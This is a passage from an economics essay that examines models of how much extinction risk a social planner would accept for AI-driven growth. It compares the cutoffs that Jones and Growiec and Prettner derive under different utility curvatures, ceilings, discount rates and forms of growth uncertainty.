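The approximation works best when extra consumption matters much more than being alive. In the benchmark with a curvature of 0.5, it gives a tolerated hazard of 4% a year, but the exact figure is 3.6%. The two differ because the constant part of flow utility, which is 4 at every level of consumption, adds up to less when humanity may not survive.

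For a discount rate of 0.2%, Growiec and Prettner enter "no TAI" at every growth rate because the sum without AI is infinite. This doesn't follow when the hazard is small, because the sum with AI is then infinite too. At 5% growth, both sums are infinite for any hazard ceiling up to 1.3% a year, and at 40% growth for any ceiling up to 11.8%. In these cases the comparison is "not defined", as it was for immediate extinction.

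The label is correct for another hazard they study, which rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no ceiling. Under steady growth, this hazard increases by the same amount every year and eventually exceeds any fixed growth rate of utility, so the sum with AI is always finite.

Extinction risks unrelated to AI, such as asteroids or nuclear war, add a background hazard to both futures. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the sum without AI is finite only if this hazard exceeds 0.325% a year, which implies an average survival time of about 300 years. Growiec and Prettner put humanity's expected lifespan under natural risks alone at a few hundred thousand years or more. Nuclear and biological weapons might shorten it by a factor of 10 to 100, but in most cases the hazard would still be too small to make the sum finite.

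A background hazard can also make a sum finite without changing the decision. In the boundary case of 10% growth and a 3% discount rate, a hazard of one in a million a year is enough to make the sum finite, but the cutoff for immediate extinction would still be above 99.99%.

### Uncertain growth

All these comparisons assume the planner knows the growth rate. Growiec and Prettner leave out randomly varying growth because they think it would complicate the model without changing its main insights. But when curvature is below 1, even slight uncertainty about growth can decide the result.

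In the benchmark with a curvature of 0.5, the sum is finite only if growth stays below 4%. Suppose the planner assigns a 99% probability to AI bringing 3% growth, which gives a sum of 600, and a 1% probability to 10% growth. The expected sum is 0.99 × 600 plus 1% of an infinite sum, so it is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the probability of 10% growth were one in a billion.

A planner who declines AI today cannot rule out that a later technology will bring lasting growth of 4% or more. Any positive probability of that makes the expected total without AI infinite too, so the comparison is undefined.

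Some of these fast-growth cases may occur with or without AI, which makes the comparison harder. Suppose there is a 1% chance that growth will reach 10% whatever the planner decides. In that case, adopting AI only adds a risk of losing an infinite sum, which is an infinite expected loss. If there is also a chance that only AI would bring such growth, adopting it has an infinite expected gain as well, and the planner cannot subtract the infinite loss from the infinite gain.

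The same reasoning applies to a probability spread over many growth rates. Suppose the planner's belief about the permanent growth rate without AI follows a bell curve with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The expected weighted consumption term is then

2 × e^(−0.01t + 0.0000125t²).

The amount each year adds to the expected sum falls for 400 years, returns to its starting value after 800 and then grows without limit. The t² term comes from the fastest growth rates on the curve, which produce outcomes further above the average every year. A higher discount rate only delays the turning point, so the expected sum is infinite at any discount rate.

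Random variation from year to year can have a similar effect even when the planner knows the odds. Suppose consumption grows 30% in one year out of ten, chosen at random, and 1% in the others. Long-run growth is then almost certain to average 3.9%, below the limit of 4%, so almost every path has a finite sum, but the expected sum is infinite. The far future's contribution to the expected sum comes mainly from paths where 11.4% of years are fast instead of 10%, and growth averages 4.3%. The chance of at least that many fast years over 10,000 years is only a few in a million, but as the horizon lengthens, utility on these paths grows faster than their probability falls.

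Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, prove a general version of this result for an investor who cares about wealth at a distant date. If curvature is below 1, expected utility depends on unusually lucky histories whose probability approaches zero as the date moves further into the future. If curvature is above 1, it depends on unusually unlucky ones, and if utility is logarithmic, it depends on typical ones. This happens even without extreme shocks in any single year, because small differences in luck compound.

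Uncertainty about the discount rate can also make the expected sum infinite. Eden and colleagues relate their work to Martin Weitzman's earlier result that if the right rate is uncertain but permanent, the lowest possible rate determines how much the distant future counts. Suppose the planner in the benchmark thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. With a curvature of 0.5, the sum is infinite at the 1% rate even without AI, so the expected sum is infinite too.

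### The same problem in climate economics

Economists had encountered infinite expectations before they applied these models to AI. *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (Geweke, 2001) showed that under constant-curvature utility, small changes in beliefs about consumption can determine whether expected utility exists. Expected utility is finite at any curvature if the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve with a known mean and variance, but it can be infinite at any curvature except 1 if people have to estimate both from data.

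Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applied this idea to global warming. The model has only two dates, now and about two centuries from now. Consumption growth between them follows a bell curve. People have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for the possibility that it is much wider than the data suggest. The resulting distribution, Student's t, has "fat tails", meaning that probability falls relatively slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

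Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns disastrously low consumption. As consumption falls toward zero, the value of one more unit rises faster than the probability of consumption that low falls, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. No finite number of observations removes the problem.

For AI, the corresponding problem is extremely high consumption. If the logarithm of consumption at a future date has a fat upper tail and curvature is below 1, expected utility at that date alone is infinite. This can happen even if the future is finite, and no discount rate can fix it.

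Weitzman expected critics to respond by cutting off the extreme outcomes, and he did this himself by setting a minimum for consumption. He derived this minimum from the value people place on avoiding death. With a curvature of 2, the minimum is 1% of today's consumption if that value is 100 times annual consumption, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. He warned that any such limit replaces infinity with a finite number that may be very large and depends on where the limit is set.

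The benchmark economy has the same weakness. If curvature is 0.5 and the planner considers every growth rate from zero up to a cap equally likely, the expected sum is 578 with a cap of 3.9%, 801 with 3.99% and 1,030 with 3.999%. Nobody could choose between these caps on the evidence, but moving from the lowest to the highest nearly doubles the expected sum. As the cap approaches 4%, the expected sum increases without limit, even though every growth rate below 4% gives a finite sum.

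Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses the term "strong tail dominance" for problems like this, where the answer never settles as an analyst includes more extreme outcomes. He contrasts them with problems where extreme outcomes matter a great deal but the answer eventually settles. He argues that fat tails produce strong tail dominance only if they are fat enough relative to the curvature of utility, and the tails in his data on national economic collapses are not. With tails about as fat as those he finds, curvature would have to be at least 4 for strong tail dominance to occur.

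This reply is useful for disasters because countries have suffered many of them, so economists can measure how often the worst occur. They have no comparable record of economies that grow 10% a year for centuries. Steady growth is also enough to make the sums in the AI models infinite, even without fat tails.

Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem contains no policy choice. A government can learn little about what to do from an infinite expected loss if no available policy can affect it. Other critics, including Larry Karp, note that an infinite value for the first unit of consumption saved for the future does not mean that society should save everything. Once the future has some guaranteed consumption, further units have a finite value.

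Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, answers that this depends on whether policy can guarantee future consumption. Climate policy may only make disasters less likely, in which case the problem can be finite under every policy, infinite under some or infinite under all. Growiec and Prettner's results contain the same three possibilities: a numerical cutoff, a verdict that favours one option whatever the size of the risk, and a comparison that is not defined. The AI models include a policy choice, so the objection that the theorem lacks one does not apply to them.

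In a later reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular formulation of them. Millner similarly finds that economists can extend the theorem to meet the objections about policy and fat tails, but that the objection to its utility function holds.

Nordhaus illustrates that objection with an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. With a curvature of 0.5, utility rises without limit as consumption grows, and the planner in the benchmark economy makes the opposite mistake. That planner would adopt an AI that left humanity a 1 in 10^1,000,000 chance of survival, because after about 77 million years of 10% growth the expected running total of welfare would exceed the 400 available without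 AI.

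## What does bounded utility change?

With a curvature γ above 1, the constant-curvature function can be written as

u(c) = ū − 1 / [(γ − 1)c^(γ−1)].

The second term shrinks toward zero as consumption grows, so flow utility never exceeds ū. Even infinite consumption, starting today and lasting forever, gives a welfare sum of only ū/ρ, which is 350 in the benchmark economy with γ = 2.

A ceiling on utility also keeps the expected sum finite when growth is uncertain. With a curvature of 0.5, a 1% chance of 10% growth and a 99% chance of 3% growth made the expected sum infinite. With a curvature of 2, the same probabilities give 0.99 × 330 + 0.01 × 341.7, or about 330.1. If the 1% were a chance of infinite consumption from the first day, the expected sum would still be only 330.2.

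The planner accepts more extinction risk when the ceiling on flow utility is further above today's level, which is 6. Suppose consumption would stay at today's level forever without AI, and AI would give survivors infinite consumption. With a ceiling of 7, the planner accepts at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction, or 14%, because a 6-in-7 chance of a utility of 7 has an expected value of 6. With a ceiling of 24, the planner accepts up to 75%.

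### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones begins with a simple model in which the planner chooses how long to run an AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. To keep the algebra short, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Without the AI there is no growth.

One more year of use brings a 1% chance of losing every future year of life, each worth v(c) years of consumption. It also adds 10% to consumption in each of those years. The discount rate scales the loss and the gain equally, so it cancels. The planner keeps the AI running until

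v(c) = growth rate / yearly risk = 10% / 1% = 10.

The value-of-life ratio v(c) is 6 today. At a curvature of 1 or more, it rises as people get richer, and the curvature determines how quickly it reaches 10.

| Curvature γ | v(c) | Consumption when v = 10 | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

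With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a 55-fold rise in consumption. By comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With a utility curvature of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57%.

The planner chooses to stop at these risks, which are lower than the highest risks the planner would accept for the same reward. In the log case, a 55-fold rise increases flow utility from 6 to 10, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 40% if the rise were offered as a single take-it-or-leave-it gamble.

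Jones called the one-in-three result surprising in an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The result also depends heavily on the 1% yearly risk, which Jones made up for illustration. If the risk is 2% instead, the planner never switches the AI on at any of the three curvatures, because the ratio of growth to risk is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. The log planner therefore goes from 40 years of use to none.

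Jones leaves out curvatures below 1 here, but with them the sum is infinite again. With γ = 0.5, v(c) is 2 + 4/√c, which falls as people get richer and never reaches 10. Each year of using AI makes the next one more attractive, so there is no best time to stop. After 100 years, humanity has a 37% chance of being alive and the survivors have a flow utility of about 301, so expected flow utility is 111, compared with 6 today. After 200 years, the chance of survival is 14% and expected flow utility is almost 6,000.

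A yearly extinction risk of 2% doesn't stop expected flow utility from growing without limit. Expected flow utility dips slightly below 6 at first, recovers during the twelfth year and then keeps growing.

Assuming there is no growth without AI makes the gamble look better than it is. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a blog post that takes its title from Jones's paper and extends the model, adds 2% growth in the years when the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. In one case, these changes cut the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer uses the AI at all.

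The benchmark economy gives a similar result. With log utility, a year of 10% growth instead of 2% adds 0.08/0.02 = 4 to the welfare sum. A 1% risk of extinction lowers the expected sum by 1%, or 3.5 at the start, when the sum is 350. The planner therefore uses the AI until the sum reaches 400, where the expected loss equals the gain. That takes 10 years instead of 40 and brings a total risk of about 10% instead of 33%. With a curvature of 2, the first year of use would add 2 to the sum but the risk would subtract 3.25, so the planner never uses the AI.

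### Steady growth and an immediate singularity

Jones's richer model is the one behind the extinction cutoff, δ*. With a curvature of 2, the benchmark totals are:

- without AI: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325
- with 10% growth: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7
- with an immediate singularity: 350

The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% for 10% growth and 1 − 325/350 = 7.1% for a singularity. Jones reports both figures, along with those for curvatures of 1.01 and 3. The table adds cutoffs for two curvatures in between, calculated the same way.

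| Curvature γ | Ceiling ū | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 36% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.1 | 16 | 26% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

If the curvature of utility is 1 or below, the planner accepts any extinction risk short of certainty in exchange for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses curvatures above 1.

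Why is infinite consumption worth so little when the curvature is 2? Part of the answer is the low ceiling, and part is that ordinary growth gets close to it anyway. Flow utility reaches 6.9 when consumption is ten times today's level. That takes 115 years at 2% growth and 23 years at 10%, so AI only brings a nearly complete gain forward by about 90 years. Jones's formula for the singularity cutoff separates the two parts:

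δ* = 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g/ρ],

where v is today's value-of-life ratio and g is growth without AI. The first factor is the distance from today's flow utility to the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. Here it is 1/7. The second is the share of that gain which ordinary growth would not have delivered, after discounting, and here it is 1/2. Their product is 1/14, or 7.1%.

Jones told SIEPR that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is a slight exaggeration with a curvature of 2, where 10% growth adds 16.7 to the welfare sum and a singularity adds 25. It is far off with a curvature of 1.01, where the extinction risk cutoff rises from 35% with 10% growth to 93% with a singularity, even though utility is still bounded.

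With a curvature of 1.01, flow utility has a ceiling of 106, almost 18 times today's level. Consumption would have to grow by a factor of about 10^30 for utility to get halfway there, which takes nearly 700 years at 10% growth. Discounting gives utility that far in the future almost no weight, so the planner behaves as if utility were logarithmic. A singularity, by contrast, would raise utility to the ceiling on the first day. Jones concludes that the acceptable risk depends critically on whether flow utility is bounded, but the 1.01 case shows that the bound must also be low to make the planner cautious.

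All these cutoffs assume that AI leaves death rates unchanged. Jones finds much higher ones if it also lengthens lives.

### How high is the ceiling?

Growiec and Prettner also use curvatures above 1, and their planner is far more cautious than Jones's. In their preferred case, the curvature is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner adopts AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage prints 0.0028%, but the table entry of 0.0028 is a probability, and their summary gives 0.28%.) At a curvature of 2, the cutoff is about 0.001%, or one in 87,000.

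Jones's cutoff at a curvature of 2 is 7.1% even for infinite consumption, about 6,000 times higher. Both utility functions are bounded and have the same curvature. The growth and discounting inputs differ slightly, but far too little to explain the gap.

The explanation is where people start. Growiec and Prettner count consumption in multiples of subsistence but describe the starting point only as today's consumption. Their results reveal the number. With bounded utility and such small risks, the cutoff is very nearly

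δ* = C₀^(−(γ−1)) × ρ × [1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g) − 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g_AI)],

where C₀ is starting consumption and g_AI is growth with AI. For a curvature of 1.5, everything after C₀ comes to 0.61. A cutoff of 0.0028 therefore means that the square root of C₀ is about 217, and C₀ is about 47,000.

A separate calculation in the paper gives the same answer. In it, a planner with log utility would give up 92% of consumption every year to avoid certain extinction a century after AI takes over. The unrounded figure fits a starting value of 47,000 almost exactly.

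If people today consume 47,000 times the bare minimum, an American who spends $40,000 a year could survive on less than a dollar a year. The 47,000 figure looks like an annual dollar amount that was not divided by the cost of subsistence.

The bound matters a great deal when curvature is high. At a curvature of 2, Growiec and Prettner's flow utility is 1 − 1/C, which cannot exceed 1. People today are already at 0.99998, so AI could make life better by at most 0.002%. The value-of-life ratio is C − 1, or about 47,000. At $40,000 of consumption, a year of life would be worth nearly $1.9 billion, compared with Jones's estimate of $250,000.

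The next table uses a ratio of 6 instead, with Growiec and Prettner's growth rates of 1.75% and 30% and their discount rate of 3%.

| Curvature | Ratio when C₀ = 47,000 | Cutoff | Cutoff if the ratio is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The starting value hardly matters with log utility, because the logarithm of 47,000 is only 10.8, but it accounts for most of the planner's caution at a curvature of 1.5. Raising the curvature from 1 to 1.5 divides the cutoff by about 160 in Growiec and Prettner's version. If the value of life stays at 6 years of consumption, the same change divides the cutoff by less than 4.

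Their other results for a curvature of 1.5 change just as much:

| Danger from AI | Limit when C₀ = 47,000 | Limit if the ratio is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a later date | no earlier than 196 years | no earlier than 63 years |
| Possible extinction in year 50, with a 0.003% immediate risk | 1.2% | 68% |
| Continuing yearly hazard | 0.009% | about 0.5% |

(For the yearly hazard, the last column assumes a constant rate. Growiec and Prettner's hazard rises toward a limit, but at their starting consumption it is already 90% of the way there.)

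Growiec and Prettner conclude that, with realistic risk aversion, the planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it were almost completely safe. That conclusion requires both the very high value of life and the curvature of the utility function. They quote estimates of roughly 10–25% for the risk of AI doom from the heads of leading AI companies. A cutoff of 0.28% rules out adoption at all of these estimates, while a cutoff of 16% rules it out only at the higher ones.

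Growiec and Prettner give a reason to treat humanity's survival differently from an individual's. They cite work in evolutionary theory which finds that a population should fear a risk shared by everyone more than the same risk spread across individuals. A planner who agreed might well place a higher value on life and use a ratio above 6, but that would not justify a ratio of 10.8 at one curvature and 47,000 at another. The ratio changes only because their function puts a single starting value into different formulas.

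### A ceiling without high curvature

With the constant-curvature function and a value-of-life ratio of 6, the ceiling is 6 + 1/(γ − 1), so a planner can raise the ceiling only by lowering the curvature γ. To see whether the ceiling or the curvature produces the caution, we can take the benchmark function for a curvature of 0.5, which is 4 + 2√c, and make it flat beyond some level of consumption above today's. Today's flow utility and the value-of-life ratio are both still 6.

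Suppose flow utility stops rising at 24, its value when consumption is 100 times today's. Without AI, consumption takes 230 years to reach that level, so the limit lowers the welfare sum only from 400 to 390. With AI, it takes 46 years. Those years contribute 319 to the sum, and all later years contribute 478. The total is 797 instead of infinity, so the cutoff for extinction risk is 1 − 390/797, or 51%. For an immediate singularity, the total is 24/0.02 = 1,200 and the cutoff is about 68%.

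| Utility stops rising when consumption reaches | Ceiling | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times today's | 7 | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 10 times | 10.3 | 21% | 29% |
| 100 times | 24 | 51% | 68% |
| 10,000 times | 204 | 86% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 times | 2,004 | 96% | 99.6% |

The first row is the closest comparison with a curvature of 2. Both functions have a ceiling of 7, and today they have the same slope and a flow utility of 6. The cutoffs are 3.6% and 4.8% for the capped square root, and 4.9% and 7.1% for a curvature of 2. The capped square root is less curved but makes the planner slightly more cautious, because utility reaches its ceiling after 41 years of ordinary growth instead of approaching it for centuries. So the low ceiling keeps Jones's cutoffs in single digits, and high curvature is only one way to get a low ceiling.

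The lower rows are all finite and have the same curvature below the cap, but their answers span almost the whole possible range. A planner who knows only that utility is bounded can conclude little more than that the right cutoff is below 100%.

The limit, where more consumption stops improving a life, is also hard to place. It could be $400,000 a year, $4 million (about a hundred times average American consumption), or $400 million. With 10% growth, the choice moves the cutoff from 21% to 86%. Weitzman's minimum for consumption in climate models had the same weakness.

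An abrupt cap on utility is also unrealistic, because it implies that a person still gains from a raise at 99 times today's consumption but gains nothing at 100 times. A utility function that levelled off gradually would avoid this, but the planner would still have to choose its upper bound.

A ceiling also doesn't help a planner who is unsure that it exists. Suppose the planner is 99% confident that flow utility stops rising at 100 times today's consumption, and gives a 1% chance that it keeps rising forever as 4 + 2√c. If the planner weights the two possibilities by their probabilities, the expected sum with 10% growth is infinite again, and any chance of survival justifies adopting AI.

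### Falling consumption

The constant-curvature function with γ above 1 is bounded above but not below. As consumption falls toward zero, 7 − 1/c falls without limit. It reaches 0, the utility of death, when consumption is a seventh of today's level, and below that level life has lower utility than death.

Long-run decline can therefore make the welfare sum diverge, although long-run growth cannot. If consumption shrinks by 2% a year forever, 1/c grows by 2% a year, which cancels the 2% discount rate. The discounted 1/c term then subtracts 1 from the welfare sum every year, so the sum is minus infinity. The convergence condition, ρ > (1 − γ)g, covers this case, since with γ = 2 it requires growth above −2%. With γ = 3, a decline of 1% a year is enough to make the sum diverge.

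This problem doesn't arise in Jones's model because consumption grows in every scenario. But suppose AI creates a one-in-a-billion chance that consumption permanently declines by 2% a year, and there is no such chance without AI. The expected sum with AI is then minus infinity, and the planner refuses AI even if its other possible outcome is infinite consumption. Conversely, the planner with a curvature of 0.5 adopts AI for a one-in-a-billion chance of endless growth.

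Growiec and Prettner avoid this by assuming that people die if consumption falls below subsistence. Flow utility in their model therefore lies between 0 and the ceiling, and the welfare sum is finite whatever happens to consumption. Jones's function would need a similar floor before a planner could use it for futures in which people might become steadily poorer.

### A discount rate close to zero

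Even if utility has a ceiling and a floor, the sum is finite only because of discounting. The largest possible total is the ceiling divided by the discount rate, ū/ρ, which rises from 350 at 2% to 3,500 at 0.2% and 70,000 at 0.01%.

The cutoff converges to zero as the discount rate approaches zero. With a singularity and a curvature of 2, it falls from 7.1% at a discount rate of 2% to 4.8% at 1%, 1.3% at 0.2% and 0.07% at 0.01%. Jones explains that a singularity brings only finite utility per year, while extinction would eliminate an endless future that the planner hardly discounts. On this view, no one-time extinction risk is worth taking in this limit, however great the reward.

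That explanation is incomplete, because a singularity also improves an endless number of years. The cutoff falls to zero because consumption grows even without AI. As *‘The AI Dilemma’* points out, later generations become rich under ordinary growth too, so a lower discount rate adds more to the value of the future without AI than to the gain from a singularity. In the benchmark, infinite consumption adds 1/(ρ + 0.02) to the welfare sum, which is 25 at a discount rate of 2%. As the discount rate falls to zero, this gain cannot exceed 50, while the total welfare at stake grows without limit.

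If consumption instead stagnated without AI, each year would be worth 6, compared with 7 with a singularity, and the cutoff would be 1/7, or 14%, at every positive discount rate. A very patient planner's refusal to take any risk therefore depends on confidence that humanity will get rich without AI and survive long enough to do so.

The same thing happens more slowly with a higher ceiling. When utility follows the square root of consumption up to 100 times today's level, the singularity cutoff falls from 68% at a discount rate of 2% to 20% at 0.2%.

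If the discount rate is exactly zero, both welfare totals are infinite, and the cutoff formula divides one infinity by another. A planner who refuses on principle to discount later generations would need a way to compare the two futures without adding up the welfare in each.

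## Is there good reason to think utility is bounded?

Economists can measure how fast the value of extra consumption falls at today's incomes. But whether utility has a ceiling depends on what happens at far higher incomes, so these measurements are less conclusive than they seem. Decision theorists have a separate argument for a ceiling, based on gambles with infinite expected utility. A newer argument against a ceiling starts from the fact that growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones.

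### Estimates of curvature

Estimates of the curvature γ come from the way people save, work and take risks, and they fall on both sides of 1.

The evidence on saving relies on the interest-rate formula r = ρ + γg. If people plan their spending as the formula assumes, their consumption grows 1/γ percentage points faster when the interest rate rises by one point. Hall (1988), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption*, looked for this response in twentieth-century American data and found no strong evidence of it. A response of 0.1 points would mean a curvature γ of 10, so Hall's result suggests that either curvature is very high or people don't plan this way.

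The evidence on work suggests much lower values. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) infers curvature from how people respond to wage changes. When wages rise by 1%, an hour of work buys 1% more, but the worker is also 1% richer, so each unit of consumption is worth γ% less. The benefit of an extra hour therefore changes by (1 − γ)%. If curvature were high, people would work much less after a raise, but in practice they don't. Across 33 sets of estimates, the implied curvature averages 0.71 and ranges from 0.15 to 1.78.

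People might also keep working because consumption makes work more bearable. Chetty limits the size of this effect using studies of job loss, in which consumption falls by less than 10%. The largest effect consistent with those studies raises the average curvature to 0.97. If curvature were above 2, people would cut their hours after a raise more sharply than any of the 33 sets of estimates shows.

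Estimates of relative risk aversion from studies of risk-taking vary widely. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish higher estimates, they found an average of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance.

Surveys of life satisfaction fit a curvature of about 1. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2013) found that satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, both between countries and within them, and that this relationship does not weaken among the rich. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell (2008) estimated a slightly higher curvature of 1.26 from similar surveys.

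In the benchmark economy, these values give very different extinction cutoffs for 10% growth:

| Evidence | Curvature γ | Ceiling on flow utility | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, average | 0.71 | none | any risk below 100% |
| Work, if consumption makes work more bearable | 0.97 | none | 41% |
| Risk-taking, economics | 1 | none | 36% |
| Life satisfaction | 1.26 | 9.8 | 17% |
| Risk-taking, finance (low end) | 2 | 7 | 4.9% |
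| Risk-taking, finance (high end) | 7 | 6.2 | 0.3% |

The disagreement may mean that no single number describes all these choices. Chetty concludes this about risk, because the curvature that fits people's working hours is too low to explain how they invest and insure themselves. Hammitt (2026), discussing the use of such estimates in policy, argues that every method of measuring how the value of income changes as people get richer relies on strong assumptions.

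### Incomes that nobody has had

Even a precise estimate of utility's curvature today would not show whether utility has a ceiling. According to an article from the research organisation Equitable Growth (2025), academics know little about the value of extra income to households with less than about $14,000 a year or more than about $140,000. The higher income is only ten times the lower, whereas 10% growth would raise consumption a thousandfold in 69 years.

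Suppose economists knew for certain that utility is logarithmic up to ten times today's average consumption, or about $400,000 a year. The data would still be equally consistent with three different possibilities above that level. If utility stops rising there, the benchmark cutoff is 12%. If it stays logarithmic, the cutoff is 36%. If it starts to follow the square root of consumption, the welfare sum with AI is infinite and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

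The very rich provide little evidence about whether utility is bounded. There are few of them, they differ from other people in many ways, and part of what they enjoy is being richer than everyone else. Nobody would gain that advantage if everyone's consumption rose a thousandfold.

Life satisfaction has a further problem, because surveys usually ask for a score from 0 to 10. If each doubling of income adds half a point, a person who starts at 7 reaches 10 after six doublings, when their income is 64 times higher. Their score can't rise any further, but that limit comes from the questionnaire and doesn't show whether their well-being could keep rising. People may also change what they mean by a 10 as they get richer.

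### Gambles with infinite expected utility

The theoretical case for bounded utility goes back to the St Petersburg gamble. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, the prize is 2ⁿ. The expected prize is infinite because each possible toss adds 1 to it, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play.

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people care about the logarithm of their wealth. If the prizes are multiples of today's consumption, log utility makes the gamble exactly as good as a guaranteed fourfold rise in consumption. But Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. With the benchmark's log utility, 6 + ln c, prizes of e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on, or about 7, 55 and 3,000 times today's consumption, are large enough. Each additional toss halves the probability of the prize but doubles its logarithm,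 so expected utility is infinite.

The same construction works for any utility function without a ceiling, because some level of consumption always provides enough utility for the next prize. With a ceiling of 7, the expected utility of any gamble is at most 7.

Expected utility can't rank gambles properly when it is infinite. Ord (2025) explains in *Evaluating the Infinite* that a 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble has the same infinite value as playing it for certain, and so does a version with every prize doubled. A person who went by these values would be indifferent between options even when one is plainly better. Many decision theorists have concluded that rational people must have bounded utility.

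Kenneth Arrow made this argument in economics in the 1960s. He wanted utility to be bounded above and below, so that neither very good nor very bad prizes could produce an infinite expectation. Utility can have a ceiling only if curvature does not settle below 1 as people get richer, and a floor only if curvature does not settle above 1 as they get poorer. This is a difficulty for the functions in the AI models, because no constant curvature gives both a ceiling and a floor. A curvature of 2 gives only a ceiling, which is why falling consumption can make the benchmark sum minus infinity.

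Ord objects that a ceiling changes people's values even when nothing infinite is at stake. Under the benchmark function 4 + 2√c, a guaranteed year at 100 times today's consumption is worth 24, while an even chance of death or a year at 10,000 times today's consumption is worth 102. If utility stops rising at 24, the gamble is worth only 12, and the guaranteed year becomes the better choice.

This reversal may seem like an improvement, since few people would risk death for a year of fantastic wealth. Ord's objection is stronger when the ceiling applies to the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. Creating one more happy life is then worth less if many others already exist, even if they live far away and never interact with the new person. Ord would keep unbounded utility and use a richer number system to compare infinite totals.

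That alternative has its own problem, which Ord acknowledges. An infinite price for a St Petersburg ticket is too high, because the player always wins a finite prize and will regret the trade. But for any finite price, a version of the game that stops after enough tosses is worth more, so the price is too low.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory has a drawback of this sort. They describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The person can swap it for a ticket with ten times as many years but a 0.1% lower chance of working, and can repeat the swap as often as they like. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 10,000 of them, the person has about a 1-in-22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die at once.

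Beckstead and Thomas call someone who keeps swapping reckless and someone who stops timid. Stopping is timid because it means refusing, at some point, a vast improvement to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Bounded utility makes a planner timid near the ceiling. With a curvature of 2, flow utility is 6.99 out of a possible 7 when consumption is 100 times today's. The planner would refuse a 1-in-500 risk of extinction even in exchange for infinite consumption. That may be sensible if the reward is only more goods for people who already have plenty, but it is harder to defend if the reward is a cure for widespread suffering or billions of extra years of good life.

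The St Petersburg argument also requires more than a ceiling on flow utility. If the length of the future is uncertain, expected total utility can be infinite even when no single year is worth more than 7. Ord gives the example of a planner who doesn't discount and thinks humanity faces a constant but unknown yearly hazard. If the planner considers every value from zero up to some maximum equally likely, the expected length of the future is infinite.

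The argument also gives no reason to prefer the low ceiling that makes the planner cautious about AI. A ceiling of 7 million prevents infinite expected utility from a single year's consumption just as well as a ceiling of 7.

### New goods

The models treat growth as an increase in the amount of a single good called consumption. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell questions this by imagining a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that each extra horse adds less utility than the last, and they would estimate a ceiling on utility. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than a person with any number of horses and nothing else, so the ceiling they estimated for horses would not apply to growth in general.

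*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, who had enormous wealth but died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could buy an antibiotic.

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) develops the argument with an economy that produces only food until somebody invents string quartets. Each good has its own bounded utility function, and total utility is the sum of the two. A simple function of the kind Trammell uses is x/(1 + x), where x is the amount of the good. One unit gives a utility of 0.5, 99 units give 0.99, and no amount gives more than 1.

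Suppose people have 99 units of food when the supply of quartets reaches one unit. Their total utility is 0.99 + 0.5 = 1.49, which they could never have reached with food alone. The ceiling has risen from 1 to 2, although neither utility function has changed.

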